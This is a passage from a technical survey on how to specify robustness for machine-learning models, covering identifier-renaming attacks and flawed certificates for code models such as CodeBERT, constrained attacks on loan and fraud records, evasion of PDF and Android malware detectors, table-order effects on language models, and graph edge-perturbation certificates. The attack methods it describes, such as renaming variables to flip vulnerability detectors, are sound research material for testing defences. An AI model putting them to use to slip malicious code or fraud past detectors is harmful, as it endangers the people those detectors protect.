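Without voting, accuracy on unaltered code was 61.86% and 96.72%, and voting barely changed it. At the lower accuracy, however, nearly two in five snippets get the wrong answer, and ENBECOME calculates no radius for those.

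A large radius is also little evidence that a model is accurate. A classifier that always answered "no defect" would get the largest possible radius, because its answer would never change. In a comparison of five models on defect detection, StarCoder had a larger average radius than GraphCodeBERT (1.74 versus 1.43) but lower accuracy (49.01% versus 63.10%).

### Altered names are not hidden names

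The proof requires that two programs produce the same random copies if they differ only in identifiers outside the kept set. ENBECOME's copies don't meet this requirement, and neither do CluCERT's synonym replacements. ENBECOME inserts, replaces or deletes random characters in an identifier instead of replacing it with a placeholder, so `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`.

Suppose an attacker renames `env` to `ctx`. One random edit to `env` cannot produce the same string as one random edit to `ctx`, because the two names have no letter in common. The copies therefore differ even when both names fall outside the kept set, and the model may answer differently for them. The two programs also don't produce each possible copy with the same probability, which would have been enough for a certificate.

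This can invalidate the certificate for a single renamed identifier. For example, a model might answer "no defect" whenever it sees a name longer than 40 characters. If an attacker renames one variable to a 200-character string, random insertions, replacements and deletions will almost always leave a name longer than 40 characters, so nearly every copy gets a "no defect" vote. The example is extreme, but the proof is supposed to hold for any model. Yang and colleagues also point out that a very long name can change CodeBERT's answer, because its tokenizer splits the name into many pieces.

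Using placeholders would not fix a second problem. Han and colleagues multiply β by the winning share p, so their condition is roughly p − βp > 1/2, which is easier to satisfy than p − β > 1/2. CluCERT takes the same shortcut for words, and an attacker can exploit both in the same way.

The shortcut goes back to RanMASK, by Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. They correctly defined the multiplier as the chance that the model gives the winning answer when a changed word is visible. They estimated this chance on news items and found it very close to the overall vote. But they picked the positions of the changed words at random, whereas an attacker picks the words that matter most to the model. Han and colleagues used this approximation as a step in the proof, although it is false in general.

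The letter k also has two meanings in their paper. In the description of the program, it is the number of identifiers to alter, 90% of the total, but in the proof it is the number to keep. Only the second meaning fits the reported radii. Under the first meaning, a program with ten identifiers would have k = 9, and the formula would give β = 0.9 for a single renamed identifier, which would rule out any certificate.

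The radii of 1.63 and 2.39 are therefore not guarantees for the classifier that Han and colleagues tested. The measured drop in successful attacks doesn't depend on the proof, but it applies to only the attacks they tried.

### What full masking would change

Replacing the altered identifiers with placeholders would make the copies identical, as the proof requires. The placeholders could be numbered by first appearance, so that the model can still tell the variables apart. With `total` as the only visible name, the earlier function becomes:

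```python
def v1(v2):
    total = sum(v2)
    return total / len(v2)
```

The numbers depend only on the structure of the code, so renaming `values` or `average` does not change the copy. This property and the stricter condition p − β > 1/2 would together give a valid statistical certificate.

The drawback is that the model must make its predictions with most of the names missing. For this reason, both Levine and Feizi (in one paper) and Zeng and colleagues (in another) train their models on partly hidden inputs. ENBECOME requires no training, which is one of its advantages, but a model that has only seen ordinary code might do badly on code full of placeholders.

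Once a model can cope with that, hiding every name is even simpler. Setting k = 0 in the formula gives β = 0 for any r, so the certificate covers all the identifiers. No vote is needed, because every safe renaming becomes the same text before the model reads it. Converting look-alike characters to a standard form works the same way.

Yefet and colleagues measured how much accuracy code2vec loses when a single "unknown" symbol replaces all variable names. They tested only methods that the original network had named correctly, so its F1 score on them was 100. Hiding the names without retraining reduced the score to 80.0, and training a new network without variable names gave 90.4. Numbered placeholders might do better, since the single symbol also hides which variable is which. A defence that hid only the most out-of-place name kept the score at 97.9, but the attack, which was not designed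 to get around this defence, still changed the answer for about a quarter of the methods.

Keeping a few names and voting is therefore worthwhile only if those names improve accuracy enough to justify the smaller radius and extra computation. Han and colleagues compared ENBECOME with two methods that retrain the model on altered code, but they did not compare it with hiding all the names.

### When the name is part of the evidence

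All of this assumes that renaming doesn't change the right answer. That holds for malware detection, since a program that steals passwords still steals them after its variables are renamed. It also holds for clone detection, where the label depends only on whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Maveli and colleagues include renamed copies among their equivalent pairs, using numbered placeholders, suggestions from CodeBERT or random strings as the new names.

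Defect detection usually belongs in this group too. In one example from Han and colleagues, a C function may return a pointer to memory that it has already freed. CodeBERT found the defect, but missed it when an attack renamed the parameters `nbits` and `inverse` to `mp3` and `CPUArchState`, although the renaming does not affect the defect. Logic errors are an exception because they depend on what the programmer meant to do. A function called `largest` that returns the smaller of two numbers has a bug, and renaming it `smallest` removes the bug without changing its behaviour. A specification for detecting such errors should let variable names change but keep function names fixed.

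Now consider the task of naming a function from its body:

```python
def f(price, quantity):
    return price * quantity

def f(width, height):
    return width * height
```

A good name for the first function is "total_cost", and a good name for the second is "area". But each is a safe renaming of the other, so a perturbation set that contains one and allows two renamed identifiers also contains the other. A model that gives the same answer throughout the set must therefore misname at least one of them. The specification is over-inclusive even though every program in the set behaves identically.

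code2vec should still have predicted "sort" for the sorting method, because the loops and comparisons show that the method sorts, whatever the array is called. Names matter less when the rest of the code shows more of what a method does.

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) measured how obscuring names affects code summaries written by four language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. On ClassEval, a collection of Python classes with descriptive names, GPT-4o's score for summarizing whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 when the researchers obscured the names. DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o identified one class as a Minesweeper game when it had the original names, but described the updates to a grid line by line when it didn't.

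On programming contest solutions, where variables often have one-letter names anyway, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. The models could still recognize an algorithm that turns a string into a palindrome, because the code itself shows what it does.

The drop on ClassEval is a poor measure of robustness. A reader who sees only the obscured class may also be unable to tell that it implements a game, in which case a line-by-line description is a reasonable answer. To meet a specification that required the original summary, the model would have to recover information that the renaming had removed.

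Predicting a program's output is a better test, since names have no bearing on the right answer. Le and colleagues found that the share of correct first attempts on the contest programs still fell from 85.4% to 71.2%. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a likely reason. Given a Java program with a method called `binomialCoefficient`, a model applied the familiar formula instead of following the code. This shortcut works when the name is accurate, but it gives the wrong output if, for example, a method called `compute_max` adds up its inputs.

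Unlike most tasks on code, authorship attribution, which identifies who wrote a program, depends more on style than on behaviour. Competitors in a programming contest solve the same problems, so their programs must be told apart mainly by names, layout and favourite constructions. If two competitors, Anna and Ben, write equivalent programs, a specification that requires the same answer for all equivalent programs makes it impossible to attribute both correctly.

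Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, showed that programmers can mislead attribution methods by changing names and replacing constructions, such as `for` loops with `while` loops. On contest programs by 204 people, these changes reduced the accuracy of two methods from over 88% to 1%. With such changes, an average of 77% to 81% of the other programmers could impersonate a given programmer.

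In authorship attribution, the correct answer is whoever wrote the program, even if she has disguised it so well that the text no longer contains any trace of her. Quiring and colleagues conclude that current attribution methods are unsuitable for practical use. Their conclusion is fair, but training a model to ignore every disguising change would remove much of what it needs to identify anyone. A workable specification would have to allow only changes that formatting tools routinely make, such as different indentation.

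Researchers who study attacks often pay little attention to whether names matter to the task. Yang and colleagues use the same renaming attack on models that detect vulnerabilities, recognize clones and identify authors. According to *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), the ACCENT method replaces identifiers to attack models that write comments, another task in which names help determine the right answer.

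### Must the new names sound natural?

Yang and colleagues argue that variants should also look natural to programmers. In a short function that checks whether a buffer is empty, an earlier attack renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Their own attack, ALERT, renamed it to `queue`. ALERT uses a pretrained model to generate names that fit the surrounding code, ranks them by how similar their vectors are to the original name's vector, and keeps the top 30.

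Four experienced programmers rated the new names in 100 snippets on a scale of 1 to 5. ALERT's names averaged close to 4, and the earlier attack's about 2. The programmers gave a single rating for whether a name looked natural and preserved the original meaning, so the scores don't separate the two qualities.

Even with this restriction, ALERT changed the answer for 53.6% of the snippets that a CodeBERT vulnerability detector had classified correctly, and for 77.0% with GraphCodeBERT. After further training on snippets renamed this way, the models classified about 90% of the earlier successful attacks correctly. But ALERT had built those attacks against the old models, and a new search against the retrained ones might find other names that change the answer.

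The practical argument for naturalness is that people review code. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which 21.7% of patches in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects were rejected for bad names or breaches of coding conventions. Someone trying to slip a vulnerability into an open-source project would therefore avoid names like `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Quiring and colleagues likewise require the code to be plausible when attackers want to hide their changes, for instance to blame another developer.

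Many attackers don't have to satisfy such a reviewer. Someone writing a malicious script can fill it with meaningless names, because it will still run on the victim's computer. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) found that more effective attacks generally produced less natural code. A malware specification limited to natural names would therefore leave out some of the strongest attacks. Every safe renaming preserves the right answer for that task, so there is no reason to exclude any.

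When a task uses names as evidence, a natural replacement name can be more misleading than a meaningless one. A meaningless name such as `scsqbhj` only removes a clue, but replacing `price` with `width` can suggest a different answer.

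## Records and files: valid combinations, costs and structural edits

Renaming a variable is harmless when nothing else depends on the name. In a database record, fields often depend on one another, so changing one field alone can produce a record that could not exist. Take a loan record with four fields: the amount, the yearly interest rate, the term in months and the monthly payment. The payment follows from the other three:

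payment = amount × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the monthly interest rate and n the number of months. For $12,000 at 12% a year, r is 0.01, and the payment is $398.57 over 36 months or $266.93 over 60. Suppose a model predicts from such records whether the borrower will repay.

### A norm ball around a loan

The ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the 36-month loan contains a record with a payment of $399.57 and the other fields unchanged. No such loan exists, because the payment doesn't match the other fields. The same ball leaves out an ordinary loan of $12,100 at the same rate and term. To include the 60-month version of the original loan, the radius must be at least 131.64, the difference between the two payments. The ball then also contains records with interest rates above 140% and records with negative terms.

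A radius applied to raw loan records treats changes of one dollar, one month and one percentage point of interest as the same size. Engineers usually rescale the fields first, but the result depends on the scale they choose. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives statistics for 276,685 loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. If each field is measured in standard deviations, a radius of 0.5 allows the loan amount to change by about $5,000 and the interest rate by 2.7 percentage points. If each field is scaled so that its observed range has length 1, the same radius allows the amount to change by $19,500. At this radius, neither scale allows a 36-month loan to become a 60-month one, although those are the only two terms on offer.

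*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) uses nearly 400,000 Lending Club records. It warns that unrestricted changes to records easily produce unrealistic applicants, which makes claims about robustness harder to interpret.

### Rules for which records can exist

One remedy is to keep the ball and discard the impossible records. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, define the perturbation set as

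S(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ satisfies Ω }

where Ω is a list of constraints. They take four kinds from an earlier paper, *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021):

- Some fields cannot change. In the Lending Club data, these are the 19 fields that the lender controls.
- Each field has a lowest and a highest value.
- Each field has a type. The term, for example, must be 36 or 60.
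- Some fields are related, as in the payment formula. A borrower also can't have more open accounts than accounts in total.

For the Lending Club data, the bounds are the extreme values in the training set, which can allow unrealistic records. In the 2021 statistics, the ratio of debt payments to income averages 19% but has a maximum of 999%, which looks more like a code for a missing value than a real ratio.

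To search this set for mistakes, Simonetto and colleagues turn each constraint into a penalty, which is zero when a record satisfies the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. If an attack raises the loan to $17,000 and leaves the payment at $398.57, the formula gives a payment of $564.64, so the record is off by $166.07. Their gradient attack, CAPGD, searches for changes that increase the model's error without increasing the penalties. After each step, it recalculates any field that a formula determines, so here it sets the payment to $564.64. Their combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then a slower genetic search if CAPGD fails.

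The table gives the share of bad loans that five networks still recognized, with ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The last two columns are for networks trained on altered records.

| Network | Unaltered | Earlier gradient attack | CAPGD | CAA | Retrained, unaltered | Retrained, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
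| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The earlier attack alone would have made all five networks seem perfectly robust. The experiment counts an invalid record as a failed attack, so an attack that often violates the constraints makes every network look robust. Even CAA gives only an upper limit on robustness. When Simonetto and colleagues raised ε from 1 to 5, STG's score rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. The set of records allowed at ε = 5 contains the set allowed at ε = 1, so the network can't have become more robust, and the higher score means that the search missed records it had found before.

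These scores also cover only one class, so a network that rejected every applicant would score 100% in every column. TabNet's 0.0% after retraining means it no longer recognized any bad loans. On a dataset of web addresses, the retrained TabNet recognized 99.5% of phishing addresses, and 91.8% under attack, but these figures can't be interpreted without knowing how many harmless addresses it flagged.

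In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) extended the experiment to more than 200 models and five datasets, with 7 to 360 constraints each. For networks with ordinary training, they found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the constraints and robustness to attacks that respect them. They kept the ℓ2 norm because nobody had compared the proposed alternatives with human judgement.

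Users can write the constraints by hand. TabularBench's documentation, for example, shows how to add a 48-month term by editing one line. *CaFA* (2025) instead extracts constraints from the data, as rules that forbid certain combinations of values. This saves work, but a rule may forbid a valid combination that is missing from the data only because it is rare, which makes the set under-inclusive.

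Neither approach settles whether the right answer stays the same after a change. The constraints determine which records can exist, and the radius is supposed to keep changes small enough to preserve the answer. But a $17,000 loan with a valid payment costs the borrower $166 more each month, and someone who could repay the smaller loan might default on the larger one. Nobody can check, because the data include only the outcome of the loan the borrower took out. Phishing is easier in this respect, since a fraudulent site is still fraudulent after its owner adds a slash to the address.

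### What a change costs

A fraudster doesn't care how far a changed record is from the original in standard deviations. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022), the limit on changes is their price. Let F(x) be the set of records that the attacker is able to produce from x, and c(x, x′) the cost of doing so. The perturbation set for a budget ε is

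{ x′ in F(x) : c(x, x′) ≤ ε }

The cost of changing a value can depend on the direction of the change. An attacker who wants a social media account that looks ten years old may have to buy an old one, but can open a new one for free.

Kireev and colleagues also consider what the attacker gains. If g is the value of a successful attack and τ the lowest profit worth the trouble, the attacker makes only those changes for which

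g − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

Suppose a new email address costs a fraudster $1 and a different type of payment card costs $20. With τ = 0, both changes are worth making for a $200 purchase, but only the new address is worth it for a $15 purchase. The set therefore grows with the value of the transaction, whereas a norm ball has the same radius for both purchases.

To search such a set, their program treats each record as a point in a network, linked to every record that differs from it in one field. At each step it makes the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. The resulting attacks cost 1.8 times the minimum on average, though the median attack cost the minimum.

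Twitter bots, whose owners can buy older accounts, likes and retweets, evade detection far more often under a fixed budget than when each attack must at least break even. With a budget of $1,000 per account, the attack got 80.2% of the accounts past the detectors, averaged over three types of model. Under the break-even condition, the success rate was 21.6%, because most of the evasions cost more than they were worth. For card payments, where the attacker could change the card type, the email domain and the device, the success rate under the break-even condition was 56.2%, and the average profit ranged from about $10 to $125 depending on the model.

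As with names in a program, the simplest defence is to hide every field that the attacker can change, which makes the model immune at any budget. The question is how much accuracy this costs:

| Task | All fields | Changeable fields hidden | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

A more sophisticated defence could not improve the results on the bot task. For the other two tasks, Kireev and colleagues trained models on altered records. On home loans, training against an attacker with a fixed budget gave little protection from one seeking a profit, and some settings increased the profit-seeking attacker's gains. Training against a profit-seeking attacker helped against both kinds of attacker.

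A defender rarely knows an attacker's prices, but a low estimate is safe because a model that is robust to everything an attacker could buy at those prices is also robust when the real prices are higher. But low estimates enlarge the set of changes the model must withstand, which usually reduces its accuracy. Kireev and colleagues also chose fields that don't depend on one another, so their experiments avoid the loan payment problem.

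They don't require the right answer to stay the same, arguing that an affordable attack that works is a threat regardless. This does no harm for card fraud, since a payment with a stolen card is fraud on any device. The argument is weaker for home loans, where the attacker can change 28 of the 33 fields. An applicant might pay off a credit card before applying and become a better risk, in which case the model would be right to approve the loan. But a cost budget can't distinguish this applicant from one who lies about the debt for the same price.

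### Branches of a PDF file

Files have structure that neither a list of fields nor a count of bytes captures. Someone once got a malicious PDF past Gmail's scanner by padding the file to 7,050,000 bytes, a change far larger than any byte-level certificate covers. To describe edits of this kind, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, use the fact that a PDF is a tree. Its root has branches such as `/Pages`, which holds the pages, `/Metadata`, and `/OpenAction`, which can start a program when someone opens the file. They define the subtree distance between two files as the number of branches directly under the root that differ. The perturbation set is

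D_k(x) = { x′ : the subtree distance between x and x′ is at most k }

Their classifier uses 3,514 features, each of which is 1 if the file contains a certain path, such as `/Root/Metadata/Length`, and 0 if not. Changing the metadata can alter at most 4 of these features, while changing the pages can alter up to 1,195. Measured by a norm, the second edit can be about 300 times larger than the first, but both have subtree distance 1.

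The specifications apply only to malicious files and treat insertion and deletion separately. For example, the classifier must still label a file malicious after any insertion within one branch. To check this with bound propagation, the verifier picks a branch, lets every feature that is 0 in that branch range from 0 to 1, and keeps all other features fixed. It repeats the calculation for each of the 42 possible branches. For deletions, it does the same with the features that are 1.

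The table gives the share of about 3,400 malicious test files for which Chen and colleagues could prove each property. The third and fourth networks were trained using interval bounds.

| Training | False alarms | Delete, 1 branch | Delete, 2 branches | Insert, 1 branch | Insert, all branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07% | 90.25% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
| On altered files | 0.15% | 98.51% | 87.47% | 0% | 0% |
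| For edits to 1 branch | 0.56% | 99.68% | 85.28% | 91.86% | 0% |
| Also for insertions everywhere | 1.89% | 99.03% | 58.58% | 99.00% | 88.99% |

Tests and proofs can give very different results for the same network. With the network trained on altered files, a gradient attack that could insert content in one branch failed on 84.6% of the files, but the verifier couldn't prove the property for any of them.

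Protection against more insertions also brought more false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1.89%, a mail scanner would block 189 of every 10,000 harmless PDFs, compared with 7 for the ordinary network. But the last network also recognized 50.8% of the files from an attack outside all these sets, in which malicious code is added to a harmless PDF. The other three networks recognized none of them.

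The subtree sets include files that are no longer harmful. Deleting `/OpenAction` may remove the malicious code, but the specification still requires the answer "malicious". Chen and colleagues accept this as long as the false alarm rate for ordinary harmless files stays low. This is reasonable for a mail scanner, since few people need to receive a file containing a disabled virus. It would be a poor specification for a tool that must confirm a file has been cleaned.

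### From feature vectors to working files

An attack on the 3,514 features produces a list of zeros and ones, and someone then has to build a PDF that matches it. Chen and colleagues did this with a gradient attack that could change any feature. Their classifiers' accuracy averaged 0.62% on the altered lists but was 94.25% on the real PDFs built from them, because the attack had often broken the files. Another attack changed at most 15 features per file and succeeded on every list, but none of the resulting PDFs was still malicious, because the attack had deleted the malicious code.

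Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain why this happens in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The program φ that turns a file z into its features usually has no inverse, because many files share the same features and some lists of features match no file. Changing one feature of a real file also tends to change others, which they call side-effect features. For instance, adding the path `/Root/Metadata/Length` also requires adding `/Root/Metadata` if it is missing.

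They therefore define attacks on the files themselves. A sequence of changes T produces an acceptable file T(z) under four conditions:

1. The attacker can carry out every change in T automatically.
2. T(z) still does what it should, as judged by a set of tests.
3. T(z) looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
4. The changes survive ordinary processing, such as the removal of unused code.

One earlier attack on Android malware detectors met the second condition but not the fourth. It only added entries to an app's list of requested permissions and components. Adding entries can't break the app, but a program can find unused permissions and delete them.

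With these conditions, the feature vectors that a classifier really has to withstand are

{ φ(T(z)) : T meets the four conditions }

This set is smaller than a ball of feature vectors, but it still has many members. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted pieces of other apps into Android malware. At a few minutes per app, they produced thousands of working apps that evaded both a well-known detector and a hardened version of it.

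In this definition, the tests determine whether the right answer is unchanged. For malware, a tester can run the file in an isolated virtual machine and watch what it does, as Chen and colleagues did in their later experiments. This is better evidence than any distance measure, though malware that waits a week before acting would appear harmless. Chen and colleagues considered such tests too slow for training, where they required only that files have correct syntax.

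### Monotonicity

Sometimes it is easier to say in which direction an answer may move than to say which inputs must share it. A higher income, with everything else equal, should not make a borrower look less likely to repay. A model f with a numerical score is monotonic in a group of features if

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ is at least as large as x in those features and equal in all others

This covers all pairs of inputs, so it needs no starting point, radius or perturbation set.

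A program can check monotonicity exactly in a ReLU network with few inputs. Such a network is linear within each region of its input space, so *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) visits the regions one by one and checks the sign of the slope. For example, the network max(0, a) − 1.5 × max(0, a − 2), with a single input a, has slope 0 below 0, 1 between 0 and 2, and −0.5 above 2, so the check shows that monotonicity fails above 2. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) trains a network with a penalty on negative slopes at random points, checks the result, and repeats the process with a heavier penalty until the check succeeds.

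Incer and colleagues proposed that adding content to a file should never make a malware classifier rate it as less malicious. If a classifier with this property, called monotonicity, scores a file above the detection threshold, it also scores any file made by adding features to that one above the threshold. One proof that the model is monotonic therefore covers unlimited insertions into every malicious file it detects. Chen and colleagues trained a monotonic classifier of 100 small decision trees that was provably robust to insertions anywhere for 99.04% of malicious files, with a false alarm rate of 1.78%.

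Monotonicity gives no protection when an attacker deletes content. Chen and colleagues could prove robustness to deletions within one branch for only 7.67% of the files. An attack that moved the malicious code elsewhere in the file and deleted other objects evaded the classifier every time, changing at most 10 features.

The property also rules out some useful evidence. A valid digital signature from a known publisher is a reason to trust a program, but a classifier that is monotonic in every feature can't lower its score because of one. This may partly explain why the property reduced the detection rate by 13% in Incer and colleagues' experiments on more than a million programs.

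Choosing the direction means making a claim about the task. That claim is hard to dispute for income, but for the loan amount even the comparison is doubtful, because it would compare a $12,000 loan with a $17,000 loan that has the same rate, term and monthly payment, and at most one of those records can exist.

### Row, column and key order

Some changes to structured data do not alter its meaning. The rows of a database table have no order, and neither do its columns as long as each value stays under its heading. *The Power of Order* (2026) calls a rearrangement legal if it reorders rows and columns but keeps the header row first. A table with 4 columns and 5 rows below the header therefore has 5! × 4! = 2,880 legal arrangements. In JSON, a common text format for data, the order of fields in an object does not matter either, so `{"amount": 12000, "term": 36}` and `{"term": 36, "amount":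 12000}` are the same object. JSON lists are ordered, so swapping their items changes the data.

Such changes in order don't affect a classifier that reads each field from a fixed position, because a program puts the fields in place first. Language models read the table as text, and the order affects their answers. In *MMTU* (2025), a collection of tasks on tables, shuffling the rows lowered scores, shuffling the columns lowered them more, and shuffling both lowered them most. *The Power of Order* searched for arrangements that make models answer questions about a table wrongly, and found them for both commercial and open models.

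Row order may affect models partly because they read from left to right. *From Table to Cell* (2026) measured how well models' attention picked out the relevant cells under five different row orders. In two models that read text in both directions, the result typically varied 40% and 63% less than in a model that reads only from left to right. However, steadier attention does not necessarily lead to steadier answers.

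As with look-alike characters, a program could remove the variation by converting every table to a standard form, here by sorting the rows and columns alphabetically. But the results of *MMTU* suggest that models would perform worse on the sorted tables. Models did best with the original order, in which people tend to put the name first and related columns side by side, and alphabetical order would break up this arrangement much as shuffling does.

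The data format guarantees that the table is the same in every arrangement, but the answer to a question about it may change. "Which city has the largest population?" has the same answer in all 2,880 arrangements, while the answer to "Which city comes first in the table?" depends on the row order. So does the answer to a question about who won a race, if the table lists the runners in finishing order without a column for their places. Similarly, a program that checks a digital signature on the exact text of a JSON file must reject a copy with reordered keys, even though the data are identical.

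## Graphs: counting edge changes and checking what they mean

Unlike a table of separate records, a graph shows which records are connected. Its nodes represent items such as papers, user accounts or atoms, and its edges join pairs of nodes to represent connections such as citations, friendships or chemical bonds. In node classification, a model uses the known labels of some nodes to predict the labels of others.

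In an example network of six papers, papers 2 and 3 are about genetics, and papers 4, 5 and 6 are about astronomy. Paper 1 describes a statistical method, and a graph neural network has to decide which of the two fields it belongs to. The model turns each abstract into a vector, then repeatedly combines each paper's vector with those of its neighbours, the papers linked to it by citations. The words of paper 1's abstract slightly favour genetics, and its links to papers 2 and 3 also favour genetics.

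### The edge budget

The usual perturbation set limits how many edges an attacker can add or remove. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, use one limit B for the whole graph and another limit b_v for each node v. If G has the edges E and G′ has the edges E′, the set is

Q(G) = { G′ : |E′ \ E| + |E \ E′| ≤ B, and at most b_v of these changes are at node v, for every v }

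The first term counts added edges and the second counts removed ones. A user can also declare some edges fixed, for example to describe an attacker who can add citations but not delete them.

Six papers form 15 pairs, so the set contains 16 graphs for B = 1 and 121 for B = 2, if the limits for single nodes are no stricter than B. For Cora-ML, a standard test network of 2,810 machine learning papers with 7,981 links, the set contains nearly eight trillion graphs for B = 2.

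A computer can store a graph as a table with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. The budget counts changed entries in this table, so it has the usual faults of a norm. A new link from paper 1 to a third genetics paper counts as much as a new link to an astronomy paper. One new link also counts the same for a paper with two links as for one with two hundred.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, still defines attacks by such a budget, but adds that real attackers may be able to change only some edges.

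### Voting on graphs with missing edges

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) certifies edge budgets with randomized smoothing. Earlier smoothing methods changed every entry of the adjacency matrix with the same probability. Because real graphs have few edges, this adds too many false ones. On Cora-ML, a probability of 1% would give each paper about 28 random neighbours, compared with about six real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use a high probability for deleting an existing edge and a very low one for adding a missing edge.

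The certificate is easiest to derive when the program only deletes edges. Suppose it deletes each edge with probability *p*, and an attacker adds *a* edges and removes *d* edges. As in RS-Del, which deletes random parts of a text or file, the original and attacked graphs can produce the same copy only if the program deletes every edge that appears in just one of them.

Combining the RS-Del bounds for added and removed parts gives the bound for graphs. If the winning class had a share m of the vote on the original graph, it keeps at least

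(m − 1 + p^d) × p^a / p^d

With p = 0.8 and m = 0.95, the certificate covers ten removed edges but only two added ones. Ten removals leave a share of at least 0.53, which is still a majority. Two additions leave at least 0.61, but a third could reduce the share to 0.49.

A certificate for edge removals can also protect against added edges, which attackers usually find easier to make. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that the graph may already contain the attacker's edges when the model receives it. The clean graph then differs from the observed one only by removals, so the certificate guarantees that the model would have given the same answer on the clean graph.

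If the program also adds edges, either graph can produce any copy, though with different probabilities. The two graphs differ in a + d edges, and the ratio of these probabilities depends only on how many of those edges also differ between the copy and the original. The copies therefore fall into a + d + 1 groups, however large the graph is. To find the worst case, the program assigns the winning votes first to the groups that the original is most likely to produce relative to the altered graph, then calculates how often the altered graph produces those copies.

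In one experiment, the program deleted each edge with a probability of 40% and added each missing edge with a probability of 0.002%. If an attacker adds one edge, the share of copies without that edge falls from 99.998% to 40%. If the winning class got all its votes from such copies, its share of the vote could fall to 40% too. A certificate therefore requires at most about 17 dissenting votes in a million.

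Bojchevski and colleagues found added edges the hardest change to certify, and concluded that none of the three networks they tested was really robust to edge changes. Using separate probabilities for additions and deletions still improved the certificates. For changes to the words of an abstract, which are also sparse, a single probability of 10% gave an average certified radius of 2.03 words. Deleting words with a probability of 80% and adding them with a probability of 1% gave 12.65 for removed words and 4.94 for added ones. They report an even larger gain for edges. The certificates hold at 99% confidence and use a million random copies, but certifying all the test papers in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes in total.

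### Exact answers and later certificates

Bojchevski and Günnemann's earlier method needs no random copies, but it works only for models that score each paper by its own words and then average the scores over the network. Each paper's weight in the average is the share of time that a random walk starting from the target paper spends at that paper. Changing the edges changes only these weights. If the only limits on edge changes are per node, a fast algorithm finds the worst permitted graph exactly, so the result is either a proof or a real counterexample. Adding a limit on the total number of changes makes the problem NP-hard, and the method instead computes a lower bound on the winning class's lead.

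They could certify many more papers when the attacker could only remove links. The budget for a paper with n links was n − 11 + s, or zero if this was negative, where s was the attack strength, which they varied. At s = 6, papers with five or fewer links had a budget of zero, so some of the certificates at low strengths covered papers whose own links could not change.

Two papers from 2025 extend exact checking to other models. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* handles networks that combine neighbours by sum, maximum or mean. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* allows changes to both edges and node features.

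Voting methods have also become deterministic. *AGNNCert* (2025) divides a graph into fixed subgraphs, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. If every edge belongs to exactly one subgraph, changing an edge can change at most one vote. When 60 votes split 40 to 20, changing nine edges leaves a majority of at least 31 to 29, so the answer cannot change. *AuditVotes* (2025) explains that using more subgraphs makes the vote tolerate more changes but gives the classifier less information in each subgraph. It tries to ease a similar trade-off in the smoothing method of Bojchevski and colleagues.

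A certificate for edge changes is useful only if the certified accuracy is higher than a model can reach without looking at the edges. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses the same kind of vote to protect against changes in the training data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) compared it with a plain network that reads each node's features and ignores the edges. Edge changes can't affect the plain network, so its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. The 2025 method's certified accuracy stayed below that level. The 2026 paper's own method, which also predicts links, did better.

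### A graph model with a known right answer

A network that ignores the edges also keeps its answer when the edges are good evidence for a different one. To measure how often edge budgets demand this, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, generated graphs from a known random process:

1. Each node gets one of two classes by the toss of a fair coin.
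2. It gets 21 numerical features, drawn from a bell curve around the average for its class. The two averages are K standard deviations apart, so the features reveal more about the class when K is larger.
3. An edge joins two nodes of the same class with probability 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%.

In a graph of 1,000 nodes, each node has on average 3.18 neighbours of its own class and 0.74 of the other, about the same as in Cora, a close relative of Cora-ML. Gosch and colleagues then added a new node whose class had to be predicted. Because they knew the process that generated the graph, they could calculate which class was more likely given all the features, edges and existing labels. No classifier can do better on average than one that always picks the more likely class, and they used that classifier as the oracle.

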